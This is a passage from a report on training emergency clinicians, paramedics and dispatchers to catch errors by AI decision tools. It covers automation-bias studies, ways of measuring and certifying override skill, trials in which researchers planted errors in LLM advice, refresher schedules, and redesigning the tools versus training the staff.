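Without the group that didn't see the assistant's suggestions, all 29 matches would look like automation bias. Physicians in that group made the same mistakes often enough that about 21 of the 29 would be expected even without the suggestions. The assistant may have caused the other eight or so, but the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 36.8, is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

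The high rate in the hidden group probably arose partly because the assistant's only source of information was the conversation. If a physician never asked the crucial question, the assistant lacked the answer too. A dispatch tool that relies on call audio would have the same weakness.

The assistant also helped physicians reach the right diagnosis, which was among their top three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without. These were deliberately hard primary care cases, and the physicians couldn't look anything up, so neither the benefit nor the possible harm can be assumed to apply in an emergency department. The consultations took place in spring 2025 and used models that have since been replaced. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

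A baseline also changes the interpretation of how physicians adapted advice in the complicated sepsis cases. After a poor recommendation, 38.8% of their choices were one square away from it on the treatment grid, but Sivaraman and colleagues found that 25.5% fell there without any advice, and the increase was not significant by itself. The change was clearer with good advice, when the share of choices one square away from the recommendation fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3%.

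Having some staff work through the case without the tool provides a baseline for a group. For one trainee, the closest substitute is the answer she gave before seeing the tool's advice.

### Measuring how the clinician got there

Trainers also need to record what the clinician did before deciding. The simplest measure is the number of relevant checks the clinician made, such as repeating a blood pressure reading before accepting the tool's urgency level. Trainers should decide beforehand which checks are relevant, because a nurse who opens every screen isn't checking the recommendation any better.

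Time to override should be measured from the moment the clinician could first have known that the advice was wrong, which in the stroke case is when the woman's arm drops. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a fast override can come from expertise or from a habit of dismissing whatever advice appears. Taking longer does not guarantee a better decision either. In the Madrid study, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, but their length was not independently associated with accuracy.

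What clinicians say during a simulation is useful evidence of how they rely on the tool when their job already involves talking. A paramedic who tells her partner "it would leave him at home and I wouldn't" has shown that she compared the tool's plan with her own. Asking a nurse who works alone to think aloud may prompt her to check things she would otherwise have skipped, so trainers shouldn't compare her with nurses who worked in silence.

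Eye-tracking can show whether someone went back to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* treats gaze as a complement to outcome scores. The Berlin students who looked at a reading without taking it in show why gaze can't replace those scores. Eye-tracking is also laborious, and at Imperial, physicians had to pass calibration exercises and wear a laptop in a backpack. Festor and colleagues report that seniors made up 55% of the full group but only 32% of those with usable data, so the gaze results mostly describe junior physicians. For routine training, a camera behind the trainee and a few questions afterwards are usually enough.

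Trainers can also ask trainees how many decisions they think they got right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) subtracts the actual number from this estimate. A nurse who estimates nine but got six right scores +3, and she may see little reason to check the tool more carefully until someone shows her the result.

### Checklists and agreement between observers

A checklist turns the eight skills into things an observer can mark. "Showed good critical thinking" will mean something different to each observer. These items for the stroke case are easier to mark:

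- named a hospital before the tool's recommendation appeared
- repeated all four stroke checks after the arm dropped
- told her partner which hospital to drive to and gave a reason based on the patient
- entered the new signs once the connection returned.

Each item needs a "no opportunity" box, because a paramedic can't enter new signs if the tablet never reconnects. The list should also work for the version in which the old recommendation is still right. Otherwise, observers will give credit for overriding the tool even when it is right.

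Two observers should mark a sample of recordings separately, and the trainers should then measure how well they agree. The raw percentage flatters them if nearly everyone passes an item. Suppose they watch 40 crews, each observer ticks "repeated all four checks" for 32 crews, and they agree about 34. That is 85% agreement. But two people who each ticked 80% of crews at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

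Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa for the two observers is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The observers should watch the disputed recordings together and rewrite the item.

In the Madrid study, three family physicians judged whether each diagnosis was correct and agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.90. They compared short written answers with a known diagnosis, and they didn't know whether the physician who wrote each answer had seen the AI's suggestion. Observers watching a paramedic talk, drive and type will find it harder to agree, and they can usually see what the tool recommended. A partial remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the panel's answer mark the checks.

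### Whether a short simulation can certify someone

Suppose a paramedic catches eight of ten scripted errors. Her score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is about 49% to 94%, so she might catch half the errors of this kind or nearly all of them. This interval uses Wilson's method, which Cusacovich and colleagues also used.

A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore misclassify many clinicians. A paramedic who catches 60% of errors in the long run has a 17% chance of passing, while one who catches 90% has a 7% chance of failing. Smaller tests are even less reliable. An Imperial physician who stopped both of the unsafe recommendations she was shown had a perfect score, but the confidence interval ran from 34% to 100%.

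More errors narrow the interval slowly:

| Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

If the tool is wrong in a third of cases, a paramedic must work through 150 cases to see 50 errors, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. The paramedic would start expecting errors long before the end. The test that most resembles real work is the first error after a long run of good advice, but it gives only one result per person.

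The intervals also assume that the errors are equally hard to find and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. They account only for chance variation in a small sample, not for disagreement between observers or the possibility that someone who is good at spotting stale readings is bad at noticing a missing sepsis alert. A paramedic could also catch ten out of ten errors by rejecting all of the tool's advice, so any test would need a second pass mark for following correct advice, with its own interval.

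A short simulation can still be useful for teaching. A trainer doesn't need to know a nurse's true error rate to discuss why she missed an outdated blood pressure reading. If her score misleads them, the result is an unnecessary conversation or some extra practice. But if a service uses the same score to decide who may work with the tool, a mistake could remove a good paramedic from duty or reassure everyone about a poor one.

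A short test can support some narrower decisions. A dispatcher who can't find the button that dismisses an alert, or doesn't know the standard questions to ask when the screen freezes, needs to learn these things before her next shift, and a service can decide that without statistics. To certify judgement, a service would need many cases spread over several sessions and covering more than one kind of error, trained observers, pass marks fixed in advance and a right to retake the test. It should also assess how the person works with real patients.

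If a European dispatch centre promised trainees in the briefing that their manager wouldn't see their results, it can't use those scores as evidence of competence under the AI Act without breaking that promise. A centre that needs such evidence has to run a separate test and tell staff what it is for before they take it.

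## Whether training changes behaviour, and how long it lasts

A dispatcher who passes a test after a course may have been just as good before it, so to find out whether training changed behaviour, researchers have to compare trained people with similar people who had no training or a different kind. Two experiments published in 2008, from the Berlin laboratory with the simulated space capsule, come closest to making this comparison for errors by automated tools.

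### Practising with a tool that fails

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. The students ran the life-support system of a simulated space capsule with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repair steps. They learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour and then took a 100-minute test.

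The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten faults correctly during the practice hour. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The experimenter gave these students feedback every 20 minutes on which faults they had detected, so that they would notice the aid's failures.

The test contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

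| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute just before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The warning alone had little effect at first. But after one missed alarm in the test, the students who had only heard the warning did almost as well as the others. The training taught nothing that a real failure wouldn't have taught, but it let students experience their first failure during training rather than in an emergency department, where it might leave a patient with untreated sepsis.

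Practice with missed alarms didn't protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Students who followed that diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who caught the error had opened 89%. But with 11 or 12 students in a group, the experiment was too small to rule out some benefit. Even halving the commission errors would probably not have reached statistical significance.

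The laboratory's other 2008 study, also with 24 participants, examined how thoroughly people checked the aid's recommendations. Practice with rare failures significantly reduced complacency, although the researchers thought some might remain. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier report on the same question, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more carefully than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't look at the readings any more often when no alarm was showing.

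In the laboratory's larger experiment, Manzey and colleagues showed half of 88 students an early wrong diagnosis, and those students also made fewer commission errors afterwards. So people seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A sepsis course with only wrong recommendations may leave nurses just as trusting when the tool raises no alert. Until someone runs a bigger study, trainers would be wise to include missed alerts as well.

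### The claim that training can't prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", in experts as well as novices, and that "simple practice" can't overcome complacency. Manzey knew the evidence in favour of training because he had co-written both of the 2008 studies.

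The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If "prevented" means eliminated, the Berlin results are consistent with the review, because two of the 11 students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked a fault. The results also support the review's conclusion about instructions, since most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault. And "simple practice" with a working tool gives people no reason to check it. But if the sentence means that no training reduces these errors, the 2008 experiments contradict it.

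The review's explanation is a better reason for caution than that one sentence. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency develops when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A course can't give a busy triage nurse more attention, but it might teach her a check so quick and habitual that she still does it. The Berlin students had only two small side tasks, so their results don't show whether she would keep doing it when the waiting room is full.

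### Courses in AI literacy

Many hospitals will start with a course about AI instead of simulated failures. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 60 doctors who had all taken such a course. The researchers randomly gave half of them a language model along with ordinary resources, and the other half ordinary resources only. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups spent about the same time on each case.

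The model working alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained doctors did not use some of its good advice. But LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Qazi, the lead researcher, says these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed.

All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, which covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes, so the trial measured how much the model helped trained doctors and not the effect of the training. In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model didn't significantly improve the reasoning of 50 physicians, some of them in emergency medicine. The contrast between the two trials can't be credited to the course, because they took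 place in different countries with different doctors, and any of those differences could explain the results.

A second Pakistani trial tested what trained doctors do when AI advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

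Doctors who received recommendations without these errors scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors in the error-free group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had errors in the flawed set. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been wider among those who did.

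Some of this gap probably reflects the correct advice the comparison group received on the three flawed cases, rather than automation bias. A doctor who recognised and ignored every error would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had that advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT to provide a baseline.

The trial also included no untrained doctors. Its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specified that every participant would complete the training first. The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but it isn't evidence that the course was useless, because untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many.

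Shorter teaching has produced mixed results too. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Everyone heard the lecture, so the improvement shows the effect of the chatbot, not the teaching.

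Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but their ratings didn't show whether it had helped or harmed. "Did the AI influence you?" is therefore a weak debriefing question unless the trainer also asks which diagnosis the case findings support.

### The missing trial among emergency staff

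None of these studies compared emergency or ambulance staff who had practised on simulated cases with a faulty AI tool with colleagues who had not. A search of open-access biomedical papers published since 2025 found no controlled trial of that kind either. The search may have missed one, but without such a trial, any claim that simulation training will reduce an ambulance service's AI-related errors relies on evidence from other groups.

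Each of the closest trials has only part of the needed design. *Investigating the impact of crisis management training on clinical decision-making* tested training on stress and decisions in a crisis for ambulance staff in Iran, but the training did not cover AI. *Evaluation of a Cognitive Aid Application to Improve Non-Technical Skills* used a simulated cardiac arrest with physicians and nurses in Würzburg to test an app that supports resuscitation teams, but it did not test a way of teaching people when to doubt the app.

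The missing trial would need more people than the Berlin experiments had. If 40% of untrained paramedics follow the first wrong recommendation they see, and training reduces that to 20%, the trial would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each paramedic can see a first error only once, so researchers would have to test different paramedics at each interval to learn how long the effect lasts. Testing at three intervals would take about 480 people, so several ambulance services would probably have to work together.

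### How often to repeat the training

The Berlin students took their test on the same day they practised, so their results can't show what they would have remembered a month later. The best recent evidence about ambulance staff comes from resuscitation, where skills fade within months.

In *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 35 ambulance staff in Germany to one of two schedules. One group had about two hours of initial training, then a 10- to 15-minute session every four weeks with a single resuscitation scenario and brief feedback. The other had one full day of training for the year.

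After 12 months, raters who didn't know which group they were watching scored recordings of each team from 1 to 5. The monthly group averaged 4.7 and the annual group 4.2. The difference was largest for skills such as leadership, decision-making and communication, at 4.8 compared with 3.9. The monthly group started chest compressions 13 seconds after recognising the arrest, compared with 18 seconds for the annual group. The monthly sessions probably took less time in total than the annual group's full day.

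The test favoured the monthly group because it used the standardised scenario they had practised all year. They had also rehearsed it within the previous few weeks, while the annual group had last trained a year before. The trial is good evidence that frequent practice maintains skill in a particular routine, but weaker evidence that it improves performance in an unfamiliar case. It didn't involve AI or measure outcomes in real patients.

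Moll and colleagues cite a study of real patients by Wittig and colleagues, which covered 157 resuscitation attempts in four Danish hospitals. Teams whose leader had done simulation training in the past six months had shorter pauses in chest compressions. Four or more years of experience as a leader made no measurable difference. The study wasn't randomised, and leaders who train often may be more conscientious in other ways.

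In the German trial, both groups felt more confident after the year, with no significant difference in confidence between them, although the annual group performed worse. A service that waits for staff to ask for a refresher may therefore provide it too late.

An ambulance service could use the same monthly format for AI tools, but it would need to vary the scenario, because after the second month paramedics would know that the tablet shows an old recommendation at minute nine. Over a year, a service might run twelve short cases, each with a different patient, in which the tool is right nine times, gives wrong advice twice and misses a condition once. This would take each paramedic about three hours in total. Nobody has tested this schedule, and the right interval for this skill may be longer or shorter than a month.

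### What aviation requires of pilots

Advocates of AI training for clinicians often cite the rule that airline pilots must return to the simulator regularly throughout their careers. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Lufthansa flight safety staff, reports that the European Union requires 48 hours every three years, although rules differ elsewhere. That averages 16 hours a year, so the same requirement would take 3,200 staff hours a year at an ambulance service with 200 clinicians, not counting trainers and shift cover.

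Ong and colleagues want clinicians to have regular simulations in which the AI fails, each followed by a structured debriefing. They use aviation as a source of principles instead of a blueprint, because the two fields differ. Aircraft of one model are standardised, while patients with the same disease vary. Aviation also has central, well-funded bodies to enforce its rules. Older cockpit automation has defined limits, such as the maximum crosswind for an automatic landing, and can signal when it reaches them, whereas a language model may give a confident wrong answer without any signal.

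Aviation's safety record can't show how much simulator training contributed, because airlines also improved their aircraft, procedures and incident reporting over the same decades. Training also hasn't stopped pilots from relying too much on automation. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed in San Francisco.

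Two of the habits that Ong and colleagues describe would transfer easily to emergency care. Pilots record figures such as altitude and remaining fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. A nurse could similarly count a patient's breaths every hour, whatever the sepsis screen shows. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off until they understand it again. A dispatcher with a confusing transcript could stop reading it and go back to the standard questions.

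### Practice without the tool

Someone who always works with a tool may become worse at working without it. Ong and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctors in the study had regularly used AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before. A change in patients or workload could produce a similar fall, so the study gives reason to suspect skill loss but doesn't prove that the AI caused it.

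The risk in emergency care probably depends on how much of the task a tool takes over. A dispatcher in Copenhagen handled most calls without seeing any alert, so she kept practising recognition all day. A triage nurse whose software suggests an urgency level for every patient has far fewer chances to decide unaided. Newly qualified staff face a different danger, because they may never develop a skill if software has always done the task for them. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence.

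They also propose a minimum amount of unaided practice and "surprise breaks" from AI. Pilots practise manual flying on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. By the same principle, a department would not switch off a useful stroke tool during a real emergency to see how staff cope. It could instead ask nurses to assign their own urgency level to a few low-risk patients each week before the software shows its suggestion, and hold the surprise breaks in simulated cases.

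Cases done without AI also provide a baseline. If a nurse's agreement with an expert panel on these cases falls from 85% to 75% over two years, that is an early sign of skill loss, provided the cases stay equally difficult and there are enough of them. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its image graders this way, but few other clinicians have regular checks after they qualify.

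### Retraining after a software update

Ong and colleagues note that competence with AI needs regular maintenance because the technology changes quickly. A software update can immediately make what staff have learned out of date. The Berlin results suggest one way this might happen. Trainees learned to distrust the function that had failed, so if a supplier fixes that function and introduces an error elsewhere, experienced staff may keep checking the function that has been fixed.

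An update can also change how often an alert is correct. A dispatcher who had spent a year learning that four in five alerts from the cardiac arrest tool are false would be too sceptical if a more specific version doubled the share that are true. She might be too trusting if the supplier lowered the threshold to catch more arrests.

No trial shows how much retraining an update to an AI tool requires, but the size of the change is a sensible guide. If a button changes colour, a message to staff is enough. If the update changes which patients the tool covers, which data it uses, how often it raises an alert or what it does when data are missing, staff should practise with it before their next shift using it. Two short cases may be enough. In one, the tool gets right something it used to get wrong, so that staff learn to stop rejecting its output in such cases. In the other, the tool makes an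 error that is new or that the update did not fix.

Trainers can write those cases only if the supplier tells them what has changed. A hospital could therefore ask for this information in its contract, along with a test version for them to use before the update goes live.

### Training people or changing the tool

Training takes staff away from patients, and some of the errors could be easier to prevent by changing the software. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review of AI output only works if the reviewers are reliable, and they aren't always. A better screen helps all clinicians on every shift, including those who missed the training.

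The group behind the Pakistani trials tested a change of this kind in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Beside the advice, half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating for the case at hand. This rating was the average of ratings from three other language models and was shown with a traffic light.

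According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), a red light meant the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green meant it was 100%. The screen showed a standard caution even with a green light, so that doctors wouldn't treat it as permission to stop thinking.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could plausibly be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light raised their scores.

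The trial also can't show whether cues are better than training, because every doctor had completed at least ten hours of training. It measured what cues add to training. To compare the two directly, researchers would need four groups: one with neither, one with training, one with cues and one with both.

The cues may also work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to produce the same ones. When several models make the same mistake by themselves, the cue could turn green beside wrong advice. Clinicians may also take little notice of the colours, as the Swedish dispatchers did. The dispatchers' tool used red for high confidence, whereas the Pakistani trial used it for low confidence, so a clinician who moved between two such systems would need training in what the colours mean.

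Other design changes have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on physicians reading radiology cases. They were 5.0 percentage points more accurate with a standard answer than without advice, and 2.5 points more accurate with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither difference was significant. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI support. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did more harm than good. A hospital should therefore test a new display with its own staff before assuming it helps.

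The choice between redesign and training depends largely on whether the software could detect the error itself. The examples in this table are invented.

| Problem | Possible change to the tool | What staff still need to practise |
|---|---|---|
| The triage tool uses a 45-minute-old blood pressure | Ask for a new reading before showing an urgency level | Taking the reading when the waiting room is full |
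| Someone enters a child's weight in pounds as kilograms | Require a unit and question weights that are unlikely for the child's age | Noticing that the dose looks wrong for the child in front of them |
| The sepsis tool can't score a patient without a blood count | Show "no score yet" instead of a blank space | Reassessing the patient while the score is missing |
| The ambulance tablet loses its connection | Cover the old recommendation with a warning | Choosing a hospital without the tool |
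| Nobody has recorded a litre of fluid that the crew gave | Ask about earlier fluid before recommending more | Asking the crew and examining the patient |

In the first four rows, the software has enough information to detect that something may be wrong, so a supplier could remove much of the danger for everyone. It would be wasteful to train nurses to notice a time stamp in small type when the supplier could make it more prominent. In the last row, the software can only prompt for information that must come from someone who has spoken to the crew. Training matters most for errors like this, where staff have access to evidence that the software lacks.

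Most emergency departments can't rewrite a supplier's software, so their staff will have to work around its faults for a while. Departments can use simulated cases to argue for a change. If eight of twelve nurses overlook the old blood pressure reading in the same exercise, the trainers can send that result to the supplier. When the new screen arrives, they can run the case again with nurses who haven't seen the case before.
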